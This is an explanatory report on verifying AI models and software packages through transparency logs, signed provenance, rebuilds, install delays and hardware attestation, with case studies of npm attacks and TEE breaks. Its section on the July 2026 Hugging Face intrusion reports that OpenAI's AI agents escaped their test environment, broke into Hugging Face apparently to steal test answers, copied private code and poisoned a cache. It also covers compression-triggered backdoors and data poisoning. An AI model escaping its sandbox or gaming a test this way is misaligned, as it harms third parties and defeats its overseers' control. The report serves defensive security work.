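Rekor alone cannot assure users that they are seeing the same version of a model as everyone else, although Meiklejohn and colleagues write that logging models there would do so. Go's database holds one hash for each version, so a second hash for the same version is an obvious contradiction. Two Rekor entries from one signer could be separate releases or conflicting copies of the same release. To tell which, someone has to know which model and version each entry is for, and compare them. Rekor also does not record where a user got the file. As *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) points out, a publisher who signs a package once and uploads it to two registries leaves the same evidence for both.

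### Which software could refuse an unlogged model?

Browsers and the `go` command made logging effective by running the check automatically. Voluntary schemes have done much worse. Two studies cited by Meiklejohn and colleagues found that fewer than 2% of the models on Hugging Face used the site's optional signatures for changes.

One proposal is for hubs to act first, by helping publishers sign models at upload and showing users which models are verified. This would cover many models quickly, but it would give weak protection if the hub itself were compromised. An intruder who can replace a model may also be able to display the "verified" mark, so the signature check needs to run on the user's side.

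Hugging Face's download library would be a good place to check models against the log, since many programs already use it to fetch them. The library runs on the user's machine and is usually installed from a separate site, so an intruder on the Hugging Face hub would have to tamper with it as well. Ollama downloads models from its own collection and would need its own check.

For company servers, Kliukovkin shows that the right place to check a model against the log depends on how the model arrives. If the serving software downloads loose files, only the downloading program can compare them with a logged hash, because the tools that approve a deployment beforehand don't handle the files. If the company packages the model like ordinary server software, the download step may be skipped, so the approval tools must check the model. A company that uses both methods needs both checks.

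Go's approach would suit models better than waiting for every publisher to sign. A log could record which files each repository offered under each version, and the download software could refuse files that didn't match the log. Hugging Face already gives every version its own identifier. But programs often request the latest version by name, so the log would also have to record which version was the latest at any given time.

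### The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is a useful test of what a log would have added. OpenAI was testing AI agents' hacking skills when some of them escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, apparently to steal the answers to the test. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, Hugging Face reported no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or applications, and said that its own published software had been "verified clean".

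Hugging Face published a fuller account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. Its summary, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 recovered actions over four and a half days. The company wrote that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets apparently connected to the test. No other public models, datasets or packages were affected. But the agents reached the systems where Hugging Face keeps its source code.

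*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* distinguishes between access, permission to make changes, and releases. The agents gained permission to change some of Hugging Face's code, but the company found no unauthorised change in anything it released. Its published packages and software images matched their expected hashes, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

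OpenAI's later technical report adds that the agents copied four private code repositories, modified another private repository and proposed a change to its code, which Hugging Face never merged or released. This is hard to reconcile with noze's summary, which mentions no unauthorised commits or branches. But the accounts agree that no altered software reached users.

An agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and confirmed that the accounts had write access. Someone with such a credential may be able to upload a new version of that user's hosted models without breaking into the company. Researchers had already found 1,681 leaked Hugging Face credentials in 2023.

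The hosted models were probably untouched. Hugging Face and OpenAI investigated from opposite ends of the attack, and the agents were looking for test answers, which altering models would not have given them. Still, outsiders had to rely largely on the two companies' word. The hash comparison that noze reports covered Hugging Face's own software, not the millions of models uploaded by others.

A publisher who had kept a model's original hashes could have downloaded the model again and checked it against them. Users could have checked a signed model for changes, but few models were signed. A public log of every model's hashes from before 9 July would have let anyone make the comparison, and software that required files to match the log would have refused a file that an intruder had swapped.

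An upload made with a stolen user credential is harder to catch. The hub would log it as an ordinary release, and only the account's owner could recognise it as false. Meiklejohn and colleagues suggest that the hub could confirm the publisher's identity so that signing happens automatically at upload. A thief might then also get a valid signature, depending on what the stolen credential allows. Requiring a separate login for signing is less convenient but would prevent this.

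OpenAI confirmed one substitution in its own systems. Its agents manipulated a cache of outside software so that it stored their program under the name of a trusted one. Any machine that requested the trusted program by name could have received the agents' program instead, although OpenAI found no evidence that any did. A machine that compared the download with a logged hash for that name would have rejected the substitute.

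### Bad entries, private releases and withdrawn models

A log records a malicious release just as it records a good one. Mir2k could have logged both the clean and the malicious chat templates. A similar case occurred in Go in 2021, when someone published a malicious imitation of BoltDB, a popular database package, waited until Go's public mirror had stored a copy, and then replaced the source code online with a harmless version. Anyone who read the source saw nothing wrong, but the `go` command kept delivering the malicious copy, whose hash matched the logged one. Researchers at the security company Socket found it in 2025. The permanent record had helped the attacker, but it also prevented the attacker from destroying the evidence.

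Logging can also reveal what a company wants to keep private. Each entry in Rekor shows who signed something and when, so a burst of signatures might expose an unannounced model. One participant in *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* supported the log but warned that companies must be "careful who it's transparent to". A company can use a private log during development and add the model to the public log at release. Until then, outsiders can't check the private log for a split view, but this matters little if nobody outside the company is using the model.

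Withdrawing a model is a separate problem, because log entries don't expire. If the volunteer discovers a backdoor in the clinic's model, the model's hash stays in the log and the old inclusion proof still passes. The volunteer can add an entry that withdraws the model, but a clinic that checks the stored proof offline won't see it. Even if the clinic is online, its software would have to search every later entry to rule out a withdrawal.

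Google describes a structure called a verifiable map that avoids this search. The operator builds the map by applying the log's entries in order, and a user can then look up a model's current status and get a proof of the answer. The operator also logs each new root of the map, which lets auditors check that everyone sees the same root. The clinic's software would still have to check the current status before each use, and the clinic would have to decide whether to let the model run if it gets no answer.

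## Did signed provenance protect software registries?

Signed provenance can expose a release that an attacker uploads with stolen credentials, but only if someone's software checks for the provenance. It gave no protection in two 2026 attacks on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, because the malicious packages came out of the real release process and their signed records were genuine.

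### From a written record to an isolated build

A build turns source code into the package that people install. Its provenance record usually has the same in-toto format as a model signature. The record is only as reliable as the protection around the build. SLSA's *Build* grades that protection in four levels.

| Level | Requirement | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Nothing |
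| 1 | Provenance exists, but may be unsigned | Honest mistakes, such as building from the wrong source |
| 2 | A hosted build service generates and signs the provenance | Tampering after the build |
| 3 | The service also isolates builds and keeps its signing secrets out of their reach | Tampering during the build |

The SLSA specification illustrates the difference with two older attacks. At Codecov, an attacker used leaked credentials to upload a malicious file to where users downloaded the company's software. According to the specification, provenance would have exposed the file because it did not come from the expected build. At SolarWinds, the attacker got into the build system itself and altered the software during each build, which only the stricter levels address.

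SLSA level 3 adds two guarantees to level 2. First, one build cannot influence another, even within the same project. For instance, a build must not be able to plant false files in a cache of downloads that later builds reuse. Second, the commands that a project runs during its build cannot reach the secrets that sign the provenance. SLSA's maintainers say that level 3 shifts the user's trust from every developer who can influence the build to the build service.

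Neither level covers whether the source code is safe or whether its author is honest. A package can also reach level 3 while depending on other packages that have no provenance.

### Publishing without a stored password

Maintainers traditionally publish packages with a password or an access token, and anyone who steals it can publish too. Trusted publishing replaces the stored secret with a short-lived credential for an automated job:

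1. The maintainer tells the registry which code repository and which job may publish the package.
2. When the job runs, the platform that hosts it, such as GitHub, issues a credential naming the repository and the job.
3. The job presents the credential, and the registry accepts the upload if the names match.
4. The job can use the same kind of credential to get a short-lived Sigstore certificate and sign the provenance.

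This leaves no long-lived token to steal. But the registry checks which job is publishing, not which code inside the job sent the request, so any program running in the job may be able to use the credential.

### Three attacks in 2026

On 31 March an attacker published two malicious versions of axios, a popular JavaScript library for web requests, after taking over the lead maintainer's npm account and bypassing the project's release job. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reports that earlier versions had come from a trusted publisher, but the malicious ones had neither that status nor provenance. A user's software could have refused both versions for that reason. Pnpm, an alternative program for installing npm packages, had offered a rule that does this since November 2025, but users had to turn it on.

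On the morning of 11 May, an outside attacker proposed a change to the code of TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries for building websites. TanStack's *Postmortem* explains that an automated job for measuring package sizes ran the attacker's code, which saved altered files in a cache that the release job also used. The attacker then removed the changes from the proposal and closed it, but the altered files stayed in the cache.

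At 19:15 UTC a maintainer accepted an unrelated fix, which started the release job. The job loaded the altered files, and the attacker's code took the short-lived publishing credential, so it didn't need a stored npm token. It then uploaded packages directly to npm. A second release job did the same about six minutes later. The two jobs published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages, which stole passwords and keys from the machines that installed them.

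The provenance on these packages accurately recorded that TanStack's release job had run on the main branch of its repository. The malware also republished other packages that its victims maintained. It reached more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral.

In June, a compromised employee account led to malicious packages in Red Hat's npm namespace, the group of package names reserved for the company. These packages also carried valid provenance.

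| Attack | What the attacker controlled | Provenance on the malicious versions | Guarantee that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| axios, March | The lead maintainer's npm account | Missing | Only the maintainer can use the account |
| TanStack, May | Code running inside the release job | Valid | One build cannot affect another |
| Red Hat, June | An employee's account | Valid | Only the employee can use the account |

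### SLSA's reply on TanStack

Several reports said that the TanStack packages carried valid SLSA level 3 attestations. SLSA's maintainers replied that the signatures were valid but the level was wrong. npm's built-in provenance meets level 2, which doesn't require builds to be isolated. The attack involved three things that level 3 forbids: one build poisoned another's cache, its effects persisted into a later build, and code in the build could reach the signing identity. A level 3 platform would have blocked the poisoned cache.

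The reply is right about the standard, but it does little to help someone choose packages. An attestation identifies the service that ran the build, and the user has to find out separately what level that service meets. The malicious attestations were indistinguishable from TanStack's ordinary ones, so a user who accepted the ordinary ones would have accepted the malicious ones too.

Level 3 also shifts trust rather than removing it. On GitHub, a project currently reaches level 3 by calling a shared release job instead of writing its own, so its users have to trust whoever controls that job. Isolation also doesn't protect against an attacker who takes over an authorised person's account and submits malicious source code, because the service would build that code and sign an accurate record of it.

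The maintainers say another warning sign was that both TanStack release jobs failed. The malware broke the project's tests, so each job skipped its own publishing step, but new packages still appeared on npm. The usual tools for verifying provenance don't check whether the job succeeded.

Checking the job's result could have revealed the attack but would not have stopped the packages from being published. Npm received the first packages at 19:20:39, eight seconds before the first job failed, and the second batch six seconds before the second job failed. To block them, npm would have had to hold each release until its job finished. An alert after the first failure would have come about half an hour before outside researchers reported the attack publicly, at around 19:50, so the maintainers' estimate that the check could have cut the exposure "by hours" looks too high. The check would also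 have been easy to evade. TanStack called the broken tests luck, because a more careful attacker could have kept them working and published unnoticed for hours longer.

### Refusing releases with weaker evidence

Pnpm's "no-downgrade" rule ranks package versions from a trusted publisher highest, those with only provenance next, and those with neither lowest. It refuses any version that ranks lower than an earlier version of the same package. Santos-Grueiro measured the rule's drawbacks and what it catches.

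With the rule on, pnpm refused to install only 16 of the 1,000 most-downloaded npm packages, and 76 of 997 recently updated ones. A single release, semver 6.3.1, caused 14 of the 16 failures among the popular packages. A maintainer of semver, a package for comparing version numbers, published it by hand in 2023 to fix a security flaw in an older series. It lacked the provenance that the newer series had, so pnpm rejects the fix as a "possible package takeover".

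The rule cannot distinguish a maintainer's manual fix from a thief's upload, because both lack the same evidence. Comparing each version only with others in its series would allow the semver fix, but it would also allow 0.30.4, one of the two malicious axios versions, because axios's maintainers had published 0.30.3 by hand.

Santos-Grueiro tested the rule on 12 reconstructed attacks that used stolen credentials, covering 41 malicious releases on npm and PyPI, the main registry for Python. The rule flagged 17 releases in five attacks, including both axios versions. It missed the rest because no earlier release of those packages had provenance. In a wider count of npm malware reports, only 289 of 1,654 attacked packages (17.5%) had provenance before the attack. That share is uncertain because two campaigns accounted for about half of the 289.

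The study estimates that the attackers could have got 15 of the 17 detected releases past the rule by adding evidence. For 13, provenance from the attacker's own repository would have been enough, because pnpm checks only whether provenance exists, not whose it is. The remaining two of the 15 were the axios releases, where the attacker controlled the account and could have registered a new trusted publisher.

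A stricter verification policy should require the expected repository and release job but accept any version tag. Certificates also name the branch or version tag, which can change with every release. A rule that compared the full identity raised an alert for 125 of 165 packages with at least two signed releases. Leaving out the branch and tag reduced this to 23. The stricter policy would have exposed provenance from an attacker's own repository, but it would still have accepted the TanStack packages, which came from the expected job.

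### Who publishes attestations, and who reads them

Most packages on npm, PyPI, crates.io (for the Rust language) and RubyGems (for Ruby) have no attestation to check. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (Solarin, Kalu and colleagues, August 2026) found attestations on the latest release of only 2.0% to 6.6% of packages, depending on the registry.

Signed provenance is much more common among popular packages. Santos-Grueiro found it on 51.4% of popular npm packages and 25.9% of randomly chosen ones. The study's method raises both figures, because it counted packages with provenance on any release and left out packages that rarely publish. The results suggest that an installer could start by requiring provenance from popular packages, but that requiring it from every package would reject most of each registry.

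AI coding assistants now install packages too, and they could in principle check every attestation. *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?* (Shan, 2026) tested whether they do. The preregistered study used six open-source research projects. Shan prepared nine copies of each: one unchanged, some with a valid signature, attestation or other sign of origin, some signed by the wrong party, and one with contradictory project information. Shan then asked three models to install the copies, in 1,920 trials, and scored each assistant's actions from the computer's logs rather than from the assistant's own account.

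In nine trials (0.5%), the assistants opened a relevant file before deciding whether to install. They did so in none of the 192 trials with a valid signed release and in 4 of the 192 with a valid attestation. No assistant ran a verification command in any trial, so the test couldn't show whether an assistant would notice a signature from the wrong party.

All nine cases came from one model, Claude Sonnet 5. Asking for approval before each command made no clear difference, but a script approved every request, so the study did not test the effect of human review. In a smaller test of 194 trials, three other models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, opened one more file and did no verification.

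This is good evidence that assistants rarely check provenance unprompted, but it doesn't show that they would fail if told to check. The assistants also already had the project's files on disk, so a check may have seemed less necessary than it would for a download from a registry. Shan concludes that the program running the assistant should do the verification. That fits what happened with web certificates and Go packages, where checks became common once software ran them by default.

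### Stated rules and records of the source

A package's maintainers could state publicly how they release it, so that users' software wouldn't have to infer this from past releases. Npm and crates.io already support part of this by letting maintainers block uploads made with access tokens. In Santos-Grueiro's reconstructions, that setting would have stopped the 20 malicious releases that attackers published with a stolen token alone. It would have stopped none of the 21 they published from a stolen account, such as the axios releases, because whoever controls the account can change the setting. Santos-Grueiro suggests delaying such changes and recording them in a public log, so that users have time to notice.

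None of this would have helped at TanStack, because the attacker used the approved job. TanStack's team later complained that trusted publishing involved no review of individual releases. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports that the project removed the unsafe job settings, cleared its caches and tightened control of its publishing process. Npm also offers staged publishing, in which a release waits until a maintainer approves it with a second login factor. If npm had enforced this for every TanStack release, the attacker's code could have submitted the 84 versions but not released them. The drawback is that someone has to inspect and approve every release.

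Another option is to attest to the source as well as the build. Version 1.2 of SLSA added a source track, which records who made a change, whether the project's protections were active and whether the required reviews took place. A user's software could then refuse a package if its source changes had not had those reviews.

Source attestations are most useful against someone who takes over a developer's account and tries to add malicious code. If the project requires a second person's approval, one stolen account is not enough. In the TanStack attack, source attestations would have been accurate, as the build record was, but they probably would not have exposed the attack. The malicious code never entered the main branch, and the changes that started the two release jobs were genuine fixes by ordinary contributors.

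### Building the package again

An independent party can test a package by rebuilding it from the published source on separate machines. If the project's build is reproducible, the same source, tools and instructions always produce a byte-for-byte identical file, so any difference between the package and a clean rebuild needs an explanation. Rebuilding could have exposed the TanStack attack, because each malicious package contained a script of about 2.3 megabytes that a clean build would not have produced.

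Rebuilding packages from source works best where one organisation controls how they are built. Debian, a free operating system, builds packages on its own servers and records how it built each one. Solarin and colleagues report high rates of reproducibility for Debian. On npm and PyPI, maintainers build packages in their own ways, so a rebuilder often has to work out which source version and tools they used.

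The team tried to rebuild 34,005 packages from four registries automatically, using only public information. They counted a rebuild as a match if it was identical or differed only in details that don't affect the code that runs, such as timestamps or documentation. The table covers packages without attestations. The last column is the product of the first two.

| Registry | Rebuilds that finished | Finished rebuilds that matched | Matches among all attempts |
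|---|---|---|---|
| crates.io | 74.7% | 87.4% | About 65% |
| RubyGems | 70.9% | 79.4% | About 56% |
| PyPI | 49.1% | 64.6% | About 32% |
| npm | 50.9% | 52.9% | About 27% |

The rates would be lower across whole registries, because the team left out packages with no valid link to public source code. Those made up 14.7% to 42.4% of packages, depending on the registry.

Mismatches are so common that a failed match is weak evidence of an attack, especially on npm. The usual causes were harmless, such as a newer version of a build tool or files that the maintainer's release job generated. A rebuilder would need to check the differences for something like TanStack's extra script.

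Rebuilds matched the published package more often when it had an attestation, in about 53% of attempts on npm. But using the attested source information raised the match rate by at most 3.6 percentage points compared with rebuilding the same packages without it. Most of the advantage came from the habits of the projects that publish attestations, so more attestations alone would not make packages much easier to rebuild. Recording the exact tool versions and build steps would help more.

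Google's OSS Rebuild service rebuilds popular packages and publishes attestations of the results. Of 600 widely used packages, it verified 158, while the researchers' own system verified 331. Google's service did better on the popular npm packages it already supported, where its staff had prepared instructions for individual packages.

Users can also install the rebuilt copy instead of the original, as SLSA's maintainers suggest. This avoids any tampering in the original build, even if the two files don't match exactly. It doesn't protect against malicious source code, because the rebuilt copy would contain it too.

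### Waiting before installing

The simplest remedy is to wait before installing new releases. A package manager can refuse any version younger than a set age and install the previous one, which gives researchers time to find malware. The TanStack timeline shows how much a given delay would have helped someone about to install the first malicious version.

| Delay | Earliest installation (UTC) | What had happened by then |
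|---|---|---|
| None | 11 May, 19:20 | Nobody had reported the attack |
| 1 hour | 11 May, 20:20 | A researcher had published a warning naming 14 of the 42 packages |
| 2 hours | 11 May, 21:20 | TanStack had identified all 84 versions and begun marking them as unsafe |
| 1 day | 12 May, 19:20 | A security advisory had been public for almost 22 hours |

A delay of an hour or two might not have been enough. Npm's rules prevented TanStack from withdrawing most of the packages because other packages depended on them, so the malicious versions remained installable until npm's staff removed them. A full day gave npm time to remove them and users time to read the advisory. Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, reports that the attack hit it on 11 May, the day the versions were released. A one-day delay would have kept it from installing them that day.

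Other attacks with stolen credentials followed a similar pattern. The malicious releases in Santos-Grueiro's reconstructions stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. A strict one-day delay before installing new releases would have kept out 36 of the 41, and a seven-day delay would have kept out 40. The no-downgrade rule flagged only 17, so the one-day delay would have stopped more than twice as many without using provenance. But the rule flagged all five releases that outlasted the one-day delay, so the two together would have caught all 41.

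Those figures probably overstate the protection, because they can include only attacks that someone discovered. Waiting a week would not have protected users from the malicious imitation of BoltDB that Go's package mirror served from 2021 until 2025.

Waiting to install new releases works as long as somebody keeps inspecting them in the meantime. The TanStack case suggests that malware would not go unnoticed for longer if everyone waited, since outside security researchers found the malware by examining the new releases, and the project learned of the attack from them.

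Delaying new releases also delays security fixes, which is the main drawback. Users can exempt an urgent fix by its exact version, which is safer than exempting the whole package. The setting also has to be strict, so that it refuses a release that is too new even when no older one meets the request. Pnpm has applied a one-day delay by default since version 11, but the default allows the newer release in that case. From version 11.1.3, pnpm enforces the delay strictly if the user sets it explicitly.

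## Can hardware prove how a model was trained or which model is answering?

Some processors can sign a statement identifying the program a server has loaded. If that program records its inputs and outputs, the statement can show which data went into a training run or which model answered a request. But since 2025, researchers have forged such statements with equipment costing less than $1,000, so users still have to trust whoever has physical access to the server.

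### Why training is harder to check than a build

A software package often takes only minutes to rebuild. Meta reported that the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 took 30.84 million GPU hours to train, which would cost about $62 million at $2 an hour. Almost nobody could afford to repeat that run just to check it.

Repeating the training would probably produce different weights anyway. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* attributes the difficulty of reproducing training to randomness, dependence on the data and hardware-specific optimisations. A developer can record the random numbers that set the starting weights and the order of the examples, but rounding is harder to control. In standard computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. GPUs may add the same numbers in a different order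 on each run, and the small differences can grow over thousands of training steps. Mismatched weights are therefore weak evidence of tampering.

Many developers also keep their training data secret, for commercial reasons or because the data contain personal information. An auditor who gets confidential access can check part of the run. The developer saves checkpoints of the weights at intervals, and the auditor repeats the training between a few of them, allowing for small rounding differences. If the run has 1,000 such stretches and the auditor repeats 10 at random, the check uses 1% of the original run's computation. The auditor then has about an 89% chance of catching a developer who falsified 200 stretches, but only a 1% chance if the developer falsified one.

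Most users have to rely on evidence that the developer supplies, such as a written description, a signed record or a statement generated by the hardware.

### Model cards and bills of materials

A model card is a page where the publisher describes a model's training, intended uses and limits. Weixin Liang and colleagues found cards for 32,111 (43%) of 74,970 models that were on Hugging Face in October 2022. About 74% of the cards described the training, but only 17% covered limitations and 15% covered evaluation. Hugging Face has grown a great deal since then, so the percentages may have changed.

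A complete description can still be wrong. Shayne Longpre and colleagues audited more than 1,800 text datasets and reported that popular hosting sites had licence omission rates above 70% and error rates above 50%. A model card that copies its data licences from such a site will repeat the errors.

An AI bill of materials presents similar information as a list that software can read. The main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, began as inventories of ordinary software. Both now cover models, datasets, frameworks and configurations (Koch, 2026, *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition*). The list for the clinic's compressed model could name the developer's original model, the compression program and the calibration data. If someone later found a fault in any of these, the clinic could search its lists for affected models.

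Entries in this format can still be false. Koch describes one tool that builds the list from a running service and marks each entry as declared, inferred or unresolved. Such a list is more useful than one that mixes observed facts with the publisher's claims. Koch also warns that a list of components cannot show that a system meets its requirements.

### Signed records from data to release

Signed records can link the steps in a model's history, as provenance does for a software build. Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025), in *Atlas*, describe a prototype from Intel Labs that covers data preparation, training, evaluation and deployment. For a fine-tuning run, it works like this:

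1. A program beside the training job hashes the dataset, the starting model, the code and the settings, and checks them against earlier records.
2. The job runs in a trusted execution environment, which shields it from the company that operates the server.
3. When the job ends, the program hashes the new model and signs a record of the inputs, the output and the computing environment.
4. The record includes the hash of each input's own record, so a user can trace the model back through earlier stages.
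5. The program submits the record to a transparency log based on Rekor.

Because the log only has to contain hashes, outsiders can confirm without seeing the data that two models used the same dataset. They still depend on someone trustworthy to state what the hashes should be.

The team fine-tuned BERT (a small language model) and a model that ranks search results. Training took less than 8% longer in preliminary tests. This suggests that the record-keeping adds little overhead, but it is weak evidence about the overhead for a large model. The prototype used an Intel processor as its protected hardware, and the paper lists attestation for GPUs as a gap.

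*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a common format for a similar chain, which also covers compressed copies and individual answers. It is one person's proposal, not a standard. It was published as an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many internet standards. The version dated 31 March 2026 was set to expire on 2 October 2026.

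Under the draft, a developer hashes every training document into a Merkle tree and signs the root. The developer could then prove to an author that a document was in the data without revealing the other documents, and the proof would be short even for the 15 million documents in the draft's example. But the tree cannot prove that a document was absent, and a dishonest developer could train on documents that the tree leaves out.

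For compressed models, the draft records how much compression changed each layer's weights and treats unusually large errors as a warning. This would probably miss an attack the draft lists, in which a model looks harmless at full precision but misbehaves once compressed. If the attacker has prepared the original weights for this, ordinary compression triggers the misbehavior and the errors look normal.

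Under the draft, a service would also sign every answer, together with hashes of the prompt and the model's weights. A customer could then prove what the service had claimed. But a service that secretly switched to a cheaper model could keep signing the old model's hash. The draft has a field for hardware evidence, which could expose the switch if the hardware controlled the signing key and the service could not override it.

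### How remote attestation works

A trusted execution environment keeps a program's memory encrypted and separate from the rest of the server. It can also prove to someone elsewhere which program it is running, a process called remote attestation. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP do this for a whole virtual machine, a computer created in software that shares a physical server with others. Recent Nvidia data-centre GPUs have their own version.

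Suppose the clinic stops running its model and sends letters to an online service that promises to use the same one. Its software could check the promise in five steps:

1. When the service starts its virtual machine, the processor or its firmware hashes the program that it loads. The result is the launch measurement.
2. The clinic sends a random number. The processor puts this number into a report, along with the measurement and a public key that the program has just created. The random number stops the service from reusing an old report.
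3. The processor signs the report. A chain of certificates links its signing key to the manufacturer.
4. The clinic checks the signature and the certificates, and compares the measurement with an expected value.
5. If everything matches, the clinic encrypts the letter with the key from the report, so that only the measured program should be able to read it.

The expected value has to come from someone who has examined the program. If the program is open source and its build is reproducible, anyone can compute the value. The comparison proves very little if the clinic accepts a value from the service itself.

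The launch measurement usually leaves out the weights because the program loads them later, and Kliukovkin found that serving software such as KServe doesn't verify them. A protected server could therefore run the wrong model. To prevent this, the measured program must hash the weights and reject any that differ from the named model's. It must also check the GPU's attestation before sending the weights and the clinic's letter to the GPU.

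A developer can use the same steps for a training run. The measured program hashes the data and code at the start and the finished weights at the end, and the hardware attests to that program. An outsider can then check how the model was made without seeing the data or repeating the work. But a large run uses thousands of GPUs, and every server that handles the data or weights would need to attest to the others, because any machine left out could change the result.

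### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple has combined attestation with a public transparency log since 2024 in Private Cloud Compute, which runs on Apple's own chips and handles AI requests too demanding for its phones and computers. Apple records a measurement of every production software release in the log, and a user's device encrypts a request only to servers that attest that they are running software recorded there.

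The expected value comes from the log. If Apple wanted to run special software to read one person's requests, it would have to log that software first. Apple also publishes the software images so that outside researchers can inspect them, and it has offered rewards of up to $1 million for finding serious flaws.

Attestation alone would not reveal a modified circuit board, so Apple takes high-resolution images of each server's components before sealing the server and switching on a tamper sensor. Staff inspect the server again at the data centre, with an outside observer present. Users still have to trust Apple a good deal, because it designs the chips, issues the certificates and runs the data centres. The system is designed to protect privacy and does not certify the quality of a model's answers.

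### What the protection costs in speed

The protection only slightly slows a model that runs on one GPU. Jianwei Zhu and colleagues tested Nvidia's H100 in 2024 and found a slowdown below 7% for most typical queries, and almost none for larger models and long texts. The GPU calculates at nearly full speed, and most of the delay comes from encrypting data on the way in and out. Nvidia says its newer Blackwell GPUs run at nearly the same speed with protection as without it.

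Ordinary processors can also handle smaller jobs. Spoczynski and colleagues cite work by Chrapek and colleagues, who kept the overhead below 10% for models such as Llama 2 on Intel processors.

Protection has slowed training across several GPUs much more than it has slowed single queries on an H100, because the GPUs constantly exchange results and have to encrypt each exchange. Jonghyun Lee and colleagues reported in 2025 that protection made a training step with four GPUs 8 times slower on average, and up to 41.6 times slower. Blackwell can encrypt the links between GPUs in hardware, which should remove much of this delay, so Lee's figures probably overstate the slowdown on the newest machines.

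### Attacks on the hardware

Researchers repeatedly broke the protection in 2025 and 2026. Some attacks required a small device on the server's memory connection, and others needed only control of the software that manages the virtual machines.

| Attack | Published | Access needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | 2025 | Physical, on servers with older DDR4 memory | Broke Intel and AMD memory protection |
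| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Physical, plus control of the server's software | Stole an Intel attestation key |
| Fabricked | April 2026 | Control of the server's software | Forged AMD attestation reports |
| Mior | September 2026 | Control of the server's software | Forged AMD attestation reports |
| DDRop | September 2026 | One brief visit, plus control of the server's software | Forged Intel attestation reports |

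*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes the most worrying of these attacks for AI services. The team built equipment for under $1,000 from second-hand parts and used it to take the key from an Intel machine whose security status was fully up to date. With the key, they could sign reports for programs that had no protection. They also passed the GPU check while running the work unprotected, by presenting an Nvidia report from a different computer as their own. A service could use the same weakness to promise the clinic one model and run another.

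The DDRop attack is cheaper than earlier ones and takes less time on site. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) lists $159 of parts and reports that someone can install the device in minutes. An attacker's own virtual machine could then pass as a trusted one, and Intel's stronger optional memory protection did not prevent this. The researchers call it the first active attack of its kind on the DDR5 memory in current cloud servers, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026).

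The manufacturers mostly reply that they never promised their products would resist physical attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that such attacks are out of scope, and Chuang and colleagues report that Intel cannot fix the memory encryption in current processors with an update. AMD also plans no fix, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) reports that Nvidia excludes physical attacks too. SecurityWeek reports that Intel and AMD gave the same answer about Battering RAM. AMD has made at least one exception. Its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists updates from December 2025 for another physical attack that the company considers out of scope.

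The manufacturers' position is consistent, but it leaves out the service itself, which the clinic most needs to check. A service that owns its servers has physical access to them and controls the software. If it rents servers from a large cloud company, the service's staff normally cannot touch them, so the attestation is better evidence, but the clinic then has to trust the cloud company. Chuang and colleagues report that some users of the technology have begun to check that a processor is in a known data centre, or to accept only particular processors.

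The manufacturers' exclusion does not cover the two AMD attacks that need no physical access. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* reports that Fabricked worked every time and needed no code inside the victim's virtual machine. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes another way to achieve the same result. Software flaws are often easier to fix than flaws in memory encryption. Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* explains that the company updates its list of trusted components after a fix, so that users can check for the new version through attestation. The clinic should therefore refuse reports from outdated firmware, although that check would not have detected the key stolen in TEE.fail.

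Even a genuine attestation report may come from a different machine than the one that receives the data. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attested TLS, which combines attestation with an ordinary secure connection. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none stopped an attacker from diverting a client to a compromised machine after the client had verified a legitimate one. The flaw affected Meta's Private Processing, which handles AI requests for WhatsApp.

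### Proofs and tests without special hardware

Customers could rely on a cryptographic proof instead of trusting the hardware. The service publishes a fingerprint of the weights and sends each answer with a proof that those weights produced it. The customer can check the proof without seeing the weights.

The difficulty is that a proof takes so long to produce. In 2024 Haochen Sun and colleagues needed up to 15 minutes to prove a single pass through a 13-billion-parameter model, which normally takes a fraction of a second. In 2025 the company Polyhedra reported about 150 seconds per token for the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3. At that rate, a 200-token summary of one of the clinic's letters would take more than eight hours to prove.

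Proofs of training are further behind. Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues (2024) needed about 15 minutes to prove each training step of an image model with 10 million parameters, so proving 10,000 steps would take about 104 days. Checking the finished proof took 130 milliseconds. These systems are improving quickly, but judging by the published figures, they suit only small models and occasional audits.

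A customer can also test a service from outside if the promised model's weights are public. Irena Gao and colleagues sent the same prompts to commercial services and to their own copies of four Llama models, then compared the two sets of answers statistically. In summer 2024, 11 of the 31 services gave answers that differed measurably from those of Meta's original weights. A service may have compressed the model or changed its settings, so a difference does not prove fraud. The test is cheap enough to repeat, but a service that recognised the test prompts could use the promised model for those and another model for everything else.

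### What an attested training run leaves open

An attested training run would show which files the developer used, but not whether they were safe. If the dataset contained poisoned documents like those in the experiment by Souly and colleagues, the hardware would still record the dataset's hash accurately and every check would pass.

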